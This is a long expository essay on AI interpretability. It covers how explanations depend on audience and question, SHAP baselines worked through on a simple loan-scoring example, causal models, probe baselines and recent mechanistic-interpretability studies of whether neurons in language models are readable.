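Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, use "intelligibility" to cover interpretability and its near-synonyms, and deny that it is a property of models in isolation. They argue that nobody has reason to value it for its own sake. It matters because it helps people reach their goals, and since people have different goals, they need different kinds of it. They distinguish three groups:

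- Affectees, such as the applicant, can change only the inputs. They need to know which changes would make a difference to the output.
- Users, such as the loan officer, need to know what the system is for and when it works well enough to rely on.
- Engineers need to know the internal process, because they want to change it.

Someone can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. For example, they may know that a program returns *x*² − *y*² but not whether it squares both numbers and subtracts or multiplies *x* + *y* by *x* − *y*. An Affectee can ignore this difference, but an Engineer who wants to make the program faster needs to know which method it uses.

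Zhou and Danks assign people to groups by their goals, not their jobs. An applicant who wants to know how the model calculates its scores counts as an Engineer, and people can move between groups from one moment to the next.

Zhou and Danks's step from the value of intelligibility to its nature can be questioned. Intelligibility might be the same property for everyone even if its usefulness varies with people's goals, just as a ladder's length stays the same whatever someone wants to reach. Zhou and Danks would have to reply that intelligibility has no single measure comparable to length. The *x*² − *y*² example supports them, because a person can know everything about a program in one respect and nothing in another. But they also concede that going from Affectees to Users to Engineers is largely a matter of adding information, which makes the three kinds of intelligibility look less separate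 than their argument suggests.

### Two people in the same role

A patient and a doctor may both be executors of a diagnostic model, since the doctor decides what to recommend and the patient decides whether to accept it. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, use this case to argue that roles are too coarse. The two probably need different explanations, because only the doctor has studied medicine. Even people with the same role and education may want different things. One rejected applicant may want to reapply next year, while another suspects discrimination and wants to contest the decision. The second applicant's lawyer has a different role but also wants to contest it.

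Suresh and colleagues describe what a person knows separately from what the person needs. Knowledge may be formal (from study), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience). Each type may concern machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the surrounding society, which gives nine combinations. Needs have three levels: two long-term goals (understanding and trust), seven objectives (such as improving the model or contesting a decision) and five specific tasks. One task can serve several objectives. For example, checking a model for discrimination may help an applicant contest a rejection and help a loan officer decide how much to rely on the score.

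Including personal and social knowledge changes what counts as a complete explanation. Suresh and colleagues would consider an account of a loan model incomplete if it described imbalances in the training data but left out the policies that produced them. Their example is redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods, often Black ones in the United States. Someone who grew up in such a neighbourhood may know more about redlining than the model's developer does. When the researchers applied their scheme to 58 papers on interpretability, they found instrumental knowledge of machine learning in 23 and personal knowledge of it in only two.

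The extra detail makes the scheme harder to use. Nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives make 63 pairs, and a bank can't prepare a separate explanation for each. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, return to four roles (developers, operators, validators and subjects) and assign each a typical level of technical knowledge and knowledge of the field. They rate customers low on both, which would be wrong for a rejected applicant who works as a credit analyst. They say the roles can overlap and are meant only as guidance.

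Robert Hoffman and colleagues interviewed a range of stakeholders about what they needed from explanations. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that the interviewees took up the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own. This is some evidence for describing needs separately from roles, as Suresh and colleagues do.

### Explanations that nobody understands

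Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that an explanation need not produce understanding. One of their examples is an 18-layer neural network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms by density. In principle, someone could write down every weight in the network, the numbers that encode one image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class. The classification follows from these by deduction, just as the score of 44 follows from the loan formula and the applicant's income and debt.

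Philosophers call this a deductive-nomological explanation, a deduction from particular facts and at least one law or law-like statement. Erasmus and colleagues make the same argument for three other accounts of explanation, which rely on statistical laws, causal processes and mechanisms. In each case, adding detail makes an explanation harder to follow, but it is still an explanation. They conclude that a complicated model is as explainable as a simple one, though harder to understand.

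On this view, people interpret an explanation that is hard to understand by deriving an easier one from it. A model's outputs are interpretable if someone can do this with an explanation of them. LIME's local approximations are examples of these easier explanations.

Some interpretations lose no accuracy. Suppose a network has learned to return the absolute value of any number. For positive inputs, one can say that it returns the input unchanged, which is simpler and still true. Similarly, the bank could tell an applicant with a debt of 5 that it approves people with that debt if their income is at least 6⅔. This follows from the formula, and the applicant needs no algebra to use it.

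Erasmus and colleagues treat interpretability as primarily a property of explanations, not of models or audiences. The audience still matters because an interpretation succeeds only if the new explanation is easier to understand, and they accept that this varies from person to person. An engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist or a patient cannot. So their disagreement with Tomsett and colleagues is mainly about whether the unreadable list of weights was already an explanation.

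They defend their answer by saying that nobody can understand something without having an explanation of it, but people can have an explanation they don't yet understand, as students often do. Räz disagrees, arguing that the full history of a prediction, including the training data and the whole model, is not an explanation, because nobody could understand it.

Räz also thinks that showing that something has the deductive form proves little, because some bad explanations have it too. In a well-known example, someone's explanation of why salt dissolved includes the claim that a spell had been cast on it. Erasmus and colleagues say of this case that an irrelevant addition makes an explanation worse, but the result is still an explanation. This position is consistent, but it means that a hospital learns very little from being told that a model is explainable, and still has to find out whether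 its doctors can understand any of the explanations.

### Räz's two threats to objectivity

If explanations have to suit their audience, they may stop being objective. Räz describes two threats. One is radical dependence on the subject, where an answer counts as an explanation just because the person who asked accepts it. A bank could then explain a decision by saying "the computer considered your whole situation", as long as that satisfied the applicant. The other is a lack of factivity, meaning that explanations need not be true. People simplify explanations to make them easier to grasp, which often distorts them.

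Zhou and Danks answer the first threat by distinguishing whether a system seems intelligible to someone from whether that person has the understanding their goals require. The applicant who hears about "your whole situation" may feel informed but still doesn't know how to get a loan. But they accept the second threat and say that false statements can sometimes make a system more intelligible.

Suppose the bank tells people that $10,000 of debt counts against them as much as $7,000 of income counts for them. The correct figure is about $6,667. The rejected applicant knows that paying off $40,000 of debt would be enough, and works out that earning $28,000 more would also be enough. This gives a score of 60.8, so the false statement has helped. Another applicant has a score of exactly 60, then takes a pay cut of $7,000 and pays off $10,000 of debt to make up for it. That applicant's score falls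 to 59.8, which is too low for a loan. The bank can't know how people will use what it tells them, which is a good reason to tell the truth by default, as Zhou and Danks also recommend.

Supporters of the audience view can reply to both threats by separating what is true of the model from what a person can grasp. The audience affects which facts are worth mentioning and how to phrase them, but it can't make a false statement about the model true. Räz makes a similar point about applicants who ask which small changes would reverse a decision. However loosely they define "small", the answer depends on where the model's boundary between approval and rejection lies. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) separates the evidence about a prediction from how it is communicated. Clinicians may want to inspect how much each feature contributed, while patients need accessible wording that does not alarm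 them, but both explanations can rest on the same evidence.

Räz notes that a short explanation can mislead laypeople who don't know what it omits. But telling them everything it omits brings back the overload it was meant to prevent. Räz suggests that an expert could guide each person through the differences that matter to them, which would cost much more than giving everyone the same leaflet.

### Interviews and experiments

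If interpretability depends on the audience, the same explanation should work for some people and fail for others. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) reports a case of this from interviews with 20 finance professionals, including developers, executives and regulators, held between April and November 2025. One interviewee had worked on a credit-scoring model that used unusual data, such as how often people logged in to an app. The interviewee showed SHAP plots to the bank's business team, but "the business would not understand it," because "they were so used to the regression coefficients." The interviewee had to translate the plots by hand, sorting the effects into linear, inverse and complex ones.

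Regression coefficients are not obviously easier to understand than Shapley values. The team seems to have preferred the coefficients out of habit rather than because of anything about the model. Another interviewee, a consultant who certifies AI systems, described giving end users a simple reason, such as "no, because your balance is too low", and developers and auditors more technical detail about the earlier steps.

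These are individual recollections, and Evite and colleagues found their interviewees through their own network and social media, mostly in Europe. They did not interview any loan applicants. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), even legal experts found it hard to understand explanations of a hypothetical credit decision that were meant for an ordinary customer. So an explanation can be too difficult for nearly everyone, and then asking who the audience is doesn't help much.

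A more direct test gives different people the same explanations and the same task. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people each decide on eight loan applications. Participants had either no AI, an AI without explanations, or an AI with one of four kinds of explanation: similar examples, important features, rules or counterfactuals. People who scored high on "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, did not differ significantly from low scorers in accuracy or mental effort. Both groups ranked the explanations second in importance, after the details of the application.

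This counts against adapting explanations to that trait, at least for loan decisions, although a non-significant result does not prove that the groups were equal. It is weaker evidence against the audience view in general. All the participants had the same goal, so Zhou and Danks would not have expected them to need different kinds of intelligibility, and the study did not compare people with different knowledge of lending or machine learning. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that personality has a large effect on what people can understand.

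Even for a single person, one explanation may not be enough. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) interviewed people about an AI system for credit decisions and showed them three kinds of explanation, one after another. It also gave them four questions that users might expect an explanation to answer, and no single explanation could answer all four correctly.

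## The case that interpretability depends on the question

One person may need several explanations of the same decision, so differences between audiences can't be all that matters. On another view, an explanation is good or bad as an answer to a particular question, and audiences matter mainly because they tend to ask different ones. This view developed in the philosophy of science in response to a theory that all "why" questions call for the same kind of answer.

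### Explanation as deduction from laws

That theory is the deductive-nomological account, which Erasmus and colleagues used to argue that even an 18-layer network has an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim gave its classic statement in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment because the glass warms and expands first, leaving the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass, and the level rises. Hempel and Oppenheim divide this explanation into particular facts, such as that the thermometer has a glass tube, and general laws about how glass and mercury expand. Together these entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

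They set four conditions for a sound explanation:

- The description of the event follows from it by logic.
- It contains at least one general law, and the deduction needs that law.
- Observation or experiment could test it.
- All its statements are true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes the idea behind these conditions as the view that people understand why something happened when they see that, given the laws and the circumstances, they should have expected it. The entry gives Hempel's example of why laws matter. Even if every member of the Greensbury School Board in 1964 was bald, that doesn't explain why any one of them was, whereas the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure does explain why a particular gas expanded.

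The rejected applicant's score fits this pattern, with the formula in place of the law. The formula isn't a law of nature, but it applies to anyone the bank might score, so it isn't just a coincidence like the school board members all being bald. On this account, the deduction explains the score of 44 no matter who asks or what they want to know.

The best-known counterexample is about a flagpole. Anyone can deduce the length of its shadow from the height of the pole, the elevation of the sun and the laws of light, and this deduction explains why the shadow is that long. Anyone can also use the same trigonometry to deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, credits Sylvain Bromberger with showing in the 1960s that many arguments meet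 Hempel's conditions without explaining anything.

The loan formula has the same problem. From a score of 44 and an income of 4, one can deduce that the applicant's debt is (40 + 24 − 44) / 4 = 5, or $50,000. Every premise is true and the deduction needs the formula, but the score is not the reason the applicant owes that money.

### Topic, contrast class and relevance

Bromberger raised this problem in work on why-questions, and Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, based a theory on such questions. In this theory, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the words of the question don't fully determine what someone is asking. To understand the question, we need to know the topic, which is the fact the person is asking about; the contrast class, which is the set of alternatives they have in mind; and the relevance relation, which determines what kind of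 reason they want.

Kitcher illustrates the contrast class with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

Van Fraassen illustrates different relevance relations with the question of why blood circulates through the body. "Because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are both good answers, one about a mechanism and the other about a function. The question of why the bank rejected the applicant rather than approving the loan also has several true answers. The applicant's debt was too high for their income. The bank set the pass mark at 60 to limit its losses. Past borrowers with large debts often defaulted, so the developer's fitting procedure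 gave debt a negative weight. A person who wanted one of these answers may have no use for the other two.

A why-question also presupposes that its topic is true and that the alternatives are false. If either presupposition is wrong, the right response is to correct it. Suppose the applicant asks, "Why did you reject me when you would approve the average applicant?" The bank should reply that it wouldn't approve the average applicant, who scores only 58. SHAP with the average applicant as its baseline still produces −6 and −8, and the applicant couldn't tell from those numbers that the question rests on a mistake.

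Van Fraassen also thought the theory solved the flagpole problem, and told a story to show how. A guest complains that the shadow of a tower spoils his host's terrace. The host says he built the tower in 1930 and made its height in feet match the age Marie Antoinette would have been that year. A maid says instead that the host killed a woman he loved and vowed that the shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love, so the tower had to be that tall. If the maid is right, the length of the shadow helps explain the height of the tower. Likewise, someone with an income of 5 might pay their debt down to exactly 2.5 to score 60, and the score would then help explain the debt.

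Kitcher replies that the builder's plan explains the tower's height. When nobody has planned the shadow, the theory still has to account for why calculating the height from the shadow explains nothing. This objection seems right for the loan model too. The bank calculates the score from the debt, and asking a different question doesn't reverse that. But Kitcher considers van Fraassen's concepts valuable for any theory of explanation, and the idea of a contrast class doesn't depend on the story of the tower.

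In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, another chapter of the same book, van Fraassen describes the word "explains" as "radically context-dependent". He concludes that if explanatory power depends partly on people's interests, it may be a reason to use a theory, but it doesn't make the theory more likely to be true. Similarly, the loan officer has no reason to think that a model predicts better because its explanations are satisfying.

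### One applicant against four baselines

In SHAP, the baseline specifies the contrast. Suppose that a typical approved applicant has an income of 7 and a debt of 2, and so scores 40 + 42 − 8 = 74. Comparing the rejected applicant with this person gives:

- Income: 6 × (4 − 7) = −18
- Debt: −4 × (5 − 2) = −12
- Sum: −30

Against the average applicant, debt had the larger attribution, at −8 to income's −6. With the new contrast, income has the larger attribution, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

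Specifying that the baseline should be someone the bank approves isn't enough. The last two people in this table both score exactly 60, but using them as baselines gives opposite answers about debt.

| Baseline | Income | Debt | Score | Attribution to income | Attribution to debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 5 | 3 | 58 | −6 | −8 |
| Typical approved applicant | 7 | 2 | 74 | −18 | −12 |
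| Borderline applicant with little debt | 5 | 2.5 | 60 | −6 | −10 |
| Borderline applicant with a high income | 7 | 5.5 | 60 | −18 | +2 |

In the last row the rejected applicant's debt counts in their favour, because the other person owes even more.

Someone who thinks that interpretability belongs to the model can point out that every row follows from the formula and the applicants' figures, and that the weights are 6 and −4 throughout. This is true, and it means that the attributions aren't subjective. But the formula can't settle which feature mattered more to the rejection until someone chooses the comparison. A chart of attributions that doesn't name its baseline therefore leaves out part of the question it answers. (With correlated features, the analyst has a further choice to make, because versions of SHAP handle them differently.)

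### More than one alternative

Many models choose among several outcomes, so an input may count strongly against one alternative and not at all against another. Van Fraassen proposed judging an answer partly by how far it favours the topic over the rest of the contrast class, which it can do even while lowering the topic's probability. In one of his examples, ten outcomes each start with a probability of about 9.9%. After the answer, one has a probability of 9% and the other nine have about 0.001% each. That outcome has become slightly less likely, but it is now about 9,000 times as likely as each of the others.

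Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, brought contrasts of this kind into machine learning. They observed that most methods of the time explained why an input pointed to the model's prediction without ruling out the alternatives. Their own method measured the weight of evidence, which for an input *e* and two possible outputs *h* and *h*′ is

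$$
\log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid h')}
$$

Suppose that 80% of people with flu have a fever, as do 80% of people with pneumonia and 20% of people with a cold. A fever then favours flu over a cold by a factor of four, but not over pneumonia, so whether it explains a diagnosis of flu depends on which other diseases the doctor was considering. When there are many possible diseases, the method works in stages. For example, it might first explain why the model favoured viral diseases over bacterial ones, and then why it favoured one viral disease over the others.

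Most of the ten machine-learning practitioners interviewed were able to answer questions with the tool, though some struggled with background ideas such as how common each class was to begin with. Ten interviews can't show that contrastive explanations work better than other kinds.

### A record with several answers

*Explanation for Whom?: Hospitable Interpretability for Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, begins with a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same attribution plot and still disagree about whether it explains anything. Researchers usually judge explanations by faithfulness, sparsity (how few features they mention) and stability (whether similar cases get similar explanations). The paper objects that these criteria all concern how an explanation relates to a model, and reveal little about how it relates to what somebody wanted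 to know.

Suppose the bank gives the rejected applicant a slip that reads "Debt: −8 compared with the average applicant". The number is exactly right, the slip could hardly be shorter, and someone with slightly different figures would get nearly the same one. So the explanation does well on all the usual measures, but the applicant can't learn from it what would have got the loan approved.

The paper doesn't recommend searching for one better explanation, or writing a separate one for each audience. It proposes a record of the decision that gives a labelled answer to each of several legitimate questions and shows where the answers diverge. "Hospitality" is its name for this property. For the rejected applicant, such a record might look like this:

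| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the applicant score below the average applicant? | Mainly debt (−8, against −6 for income) |
| Why did the applicant score below a typical approved applicant? | Mainly income (−18, against −12 for debt) |
| Which single change would have been enough? | Cutting debt to 1, or raising income to about 6.7 |
| Which input moves the score more per $10,000? | Income (6 points, against 4 for debt) |

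The first two answers differ on which feature mattered more, so a bank that reduced the record to a single ranking would have to drop one of them. If the bank instead put the answers in separate documents, it could tell the applicant that the problem was debt and the regulator that it was income, and neither would find out about the other answer.

Somebody still has to decide which questions are legitimate. Statutes settle this for some questions, but a bank could leave out others it would rather not answer, such as why it put the pass mark at 60. The record could also become very long. Zhong lists why, why-not, what-if and how-to questions, plus questions about overall patterns, and each could have several contrasts. The apartment experiments suggest that too much accurate information can stop people from noticing what matters.

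The answers may also go unused. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) analyses recent conference papers and surveys practitioners, and concludes that explanations rarely influence real work and that people often generate them and then discard them. It attributes this partly to unclear formulations of the problem. A record organised by question would make the problem clearer, but people could discard that record just as easily.

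### Questions about the world, the model and the decision

Some requests for an explanation are not about the model. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) sorts these requests into three groups, with examples from lending. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the data and the world that produced it. A question about feature weights is about the model. "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about a decision.

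Karimi classifies LIME and SHAP as methods for understanding models, and counterfactual explanations as methods for understanding decisions. Classifying SHAP this way is debatable, since people mostly use it to explain individual scores.

Many researchers blame the field's disagreements on the lack of a correct explanation to check methods against. Karimi argues that this ground truth exists, in the form of the system's true causal model, and that researchers have mostly neglected to look for it. The causal model consists of an equation for each variable, showing how it depends on its causes, and a probability distribution for outside influences. Someone who had this model could work out what data to expect, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different.

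For the loan score, the causal model of the bank's calculation is just the formula. Answering the applicant's question about how to change the decision also requires a causal model of the applicant's life. With debt fixed at 5, an income of about 6.7 is enough for approval. But suppose the applicant can only get a better-paid job by borrowing $10,000 to take a course. The debt would rise to 6, and the applicant would then need an income of about 7.3. The formula gives the right score for every combination of income and debt, but it doesn't describe how a person's income and debt affect each other.

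Karimi offers a proof that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for accurate and complete answers to all these questions. The result depends heavily on Karimi's definition, which counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it matches what the true causal model predicts. The proof of sufficiency also assumes no hidden common causes, which a bank would find very hard to check.

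Even someone with the complete causal model would have to choose a contrast, since all four rows of the baseline table come from the same formula. Karimi's argument is therefore compatible with the view that explanations depend on questions. It supports the claim that a fully specified question has a correct answer, which doesn't imply that one explanation answers every question.

### Scoring an explanation over a range of questions

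*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the dependence on questions precise. It treats an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the original when someone wants to answer queries about it. A query might be what the system would output if someone changed one of its internal values. The error of an explanation *e* is its expected error over all the queries of interest:

$$
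L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\bigl[ D\bigl(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\bigr) \bigr]
$$

Here μ is the distribution of queries, which determines how much each query counts. The true answer to query *q* for the system is *q*(ℭ), the answer according to the explanation is *S<sub>e</sub>*(*q*), and *D* measures how far apart the two answers are.

Suppose a bank has two explanations of a complicated credit model. Explanation A has an average error of 0.05 on queries about income and 0.40 on queries about debt. Explanation B has an average error of 0.20 on both.

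| Queries | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% income, 10% debt | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.085 | 0.20 |
| 20% income, 80% debt | 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.33 | 0.20 |

Explanation A is better if fewer than about 43% of the queries concern debt. Nobody can say which explanation is better without knowing roughly what people will ask. According to the paper, a neural network has no single correct explanation, but finding the best one becomes an "objective inference problem" once people have fixed the queries, the kinds of explanation they will accept and the measure of error.

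This freedom makes it easy to rig a comparison. A developer who prefers A can test both explanations mostly on income. The paper acknowledges that its framework does not prevent this and asks researchers to report their choices. It also leaves out how well people understand an explanation.

Several explanations may fit equally well even when the queries are fixed. Take the lender that rejects anyone whose income is below 4.5 or whose debt is above 4, and suppose every past applicant failed both tests or neither. Three explanations then fit the past decisions: the lender rejects people for low income, for high debt, or for either. The paper analyses a tiny network with the same structure, in which two internal units copy the input and either one is enough to switch on the output. A preference for simple explanations can't break the tie, because "low income" and "high debt" are equally simple.

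An extra question can rule out an explanation. If someone with a good income had a debt of 5, the lender would reject them, so "low income" can't be the whole explanation. A similar question about someone with a low income and little debt rules out "high debt". The paper shows that if at least one explanation answers every query perfectly, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. So a bank that tailors its explanation to one narrow question may find it easier to get the answer right, but it will have less reason to think that no other explanation would have worked.

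### Probes of random networks

The paper's title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

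Interpretability methods can also find things that aren't there. One common method trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from a network's internal activity. *Dead Salmons* trained probes on two small language models, then repeated this 100 times on versions with random weights. The geography test kept the model's original word representations and randomised only the layers that process them.

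| What the probe predicted | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive | Better at every layer | Not significantly better at any layer |
| Parts of speech | Better at every layer | Significantly better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Better at every layer | Significantly better by the final layers |

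The randomised networks did well because much of the information is already in the words, and some of it survives a pass through random layers. In the geography test, the word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location.

These comparisons have different contrast classes. Comparing the probe with guessing shows that it can recover the sentiment of a review from the network. Testing whether training made the network better at representing sentiment requires a comparison with an untrained network, and this experiment gives no good evidence that it did. A researcher who reports only the first comparison may lead readers to think that it answers the second question. The paper recommends comparisons with randomised networks partly for this reason. They need little computation, since 20 random versions are enough for a test at the usual 5% level.

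### Whether anything can explain anything

If the question determines what counts as an explanation, people might justify any answer by choosing a suitable question. Salmon and Kitcher make this objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987, reprinted 1997). Van Fraassen's formal definition puts no limit on the relevance relation, so they argue that his theory lets almost anything explain almost anything.

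Kitcher shows how to construct such a case from two unrelated truths, for example that the bank rejected the applicant and that the bank has a green door. The contrast class contains only two propositions, that the bank rejected the applicant and that it did not. The relevance relation is defined to hold only between the colour of the door and this topic and contrast class. The green door is then the only answer to the question of why the bank rejected the applicant.

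*Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson 1993) discusses a less artificial example from the same dispute. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and wants an answer based on the influence of the stars. Salmon and Kitcher think we should reject the question because modern science doesn't recognise any such influence. They also think van Fraassen's theory gives no grounds for rejecting it.

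Lloyd and Anderson reply that it does. They quote van Fraassen's statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant." Science determines which factors are eligible, and the context only selects among them. Cani (2016) also defends van Fraassen in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, arguing that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

This answers the charge that anything goes, but only by admitting a limit that doesn't come from the questioner's interests. Salmon and Kitcher anticipated this reply and argued that any such limit commits van Fraassen to an objective constraint on explanation. Lloyd and Anderson think he can accept such a constraint, because people can judge what is objectively relevant only by their best theories. Both sides would reject the question about the stars, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about objectivity.

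For a machine-learning model, faithfulness can limit what counts as an explanation. The green door doesn't explain the rejection, because the formula has no term for it and repainting the door would leave the score at 44. Anyone with access to the model can check this without a theory of science. The view that explanations depend on questions therefore still needs a fact about the model.

However, more than one explanation can be faithful. The figures −6 and −8, measured against the average applicant, are faithful, and so are −18 and −12, measured against the typical approved applicant. Which pair to use depends on the question someone asks. Even testing for faithfulness requires a question, because the −6 for income is correct as a share of the gap between this applicant and the average one, but wrong as the effect of earning more.

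Also, faithfulness to the model limits which explanations are relevant only when the question is about the model. If an accident in the training data led another lender's model to subtract ten points from everyone born under Scorpio, "You are a Scorpio" would correctly explain why one applicant scored ten points less than an otherwise identical one. It would be a terrible explanation of why that applicant might default.

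## Whether knowing a model's mechanism answers every question

An auditor could discover the Scorpio rule by comparing scores across birth dates, but only if they thought to do so. Someone who could read the whole model would find the rule without guessing what to test. Large neural networks have too many weights for anyone to read them like a loan formula, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the weights calculate. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) quotes a 2021 paper in which Elhage and colleagues compared this task to turning a compiled program back into "human-readable source code". They hoped that decoding models this way would help people explain known safety problems and anticipate new ones.

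Rudin wants lenders to replace complicated models with transparent ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to make complicated models understandable without replacing them, which makes their work the most ambitious application of the view that interpretability belongs to the model.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. A typical neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total to get its activation. In a language model, each neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers use.

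Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a tiny network that has a single neuron between the inputs and the score:

neuron = max(0, debt − ½ × income)

score = 70 − 10 × neuron

The neuron is active only when debt is more than half of income. The rejected applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 5, so the activation is 3 and the score is 40. The average applicant has an activation of 0.5 and a score of 65, which is enough for a loan under the new model.

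In this field, a feature is something inside the network that carries information, such as "heavy debt for this income", and not an input like income itself. It may be one neuron or a pattern across many. A circuit is a set of connected parts that produce a behaviour. Here the circuit runs from the two inputs through the neuron to the score.

Researchers test their ideas about circuits by changing activations while the model runs. In ablation, they switch a neuron off, which would raise the rejected applicant's score from 40 to 70. In activation patching, they replace an activation with its value from another case. Using the average applicant's 0.5 would give the rejected applicant a score of 65. In steering, they add to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction.

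### Evidence that people can read neurons

The neuron in the tiny network has an obvious meaning, but researchers long doubted that most neurons in real networks had one. The AI company Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping patterns.

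Many researchers therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Rudin's objection that a second model can misdescribe the original applies to this method. The objection is weaker if people can study the neurons directly, although a description of a neuron can still be wrong. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons were as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits through the neurons themselves.

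In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that the field, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence. For example, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also retrained Inception v1 with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with at least 99% of the improved version's.

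Cammarata's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B. The audits treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and checked whether the contexts that activated a pole had something in common. About 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

These percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one concept growing new branches, but someone who classified neurons by spelling would count at least two jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against treating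 the score as precise.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tests the idea in more detail on a related model. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's specialised sub-networks, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the other passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. Compared with switching the neuron off, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at most. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

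*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. It used the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). One neuron in an open Llama model is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

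The 90% and the 1% measure different things. Someone who asks what activates the "John" neuron may find that it has two functions, while someone who asks what it contributes finds one. So even whether a single neuron is readable can depend on what people want to know about it.

The results also don't show that anyone can follow a whole model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each word or word fragment to keep the rise in error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. In Lipton's terms, the neuron studies suggest that language models are more decomposable than people thought, meaning that their parts make sense separately. But the models are not simulatable, because no one could work through all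 those parts by hand.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks the residual stream is compressed even though the neurons are not, because it needs compression much more. If so, readable neurons would still exchange information through a channel that is hard to read. Other researchers are more sceptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Both commented before the November studies, which provide more evidence than the essay did. But researchers could have a clear description of almost every neuron in a model and still understand very little about how the neurons work together.

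### Three kinds of evidence about refusal

Even a claim about one circuit can go further than the evidence for it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question: whether two things occur together (association), what happens if someone changes one of them (intervention), and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different (counterfactual). Evidence that answers one kind of question does not by itself answer the next.

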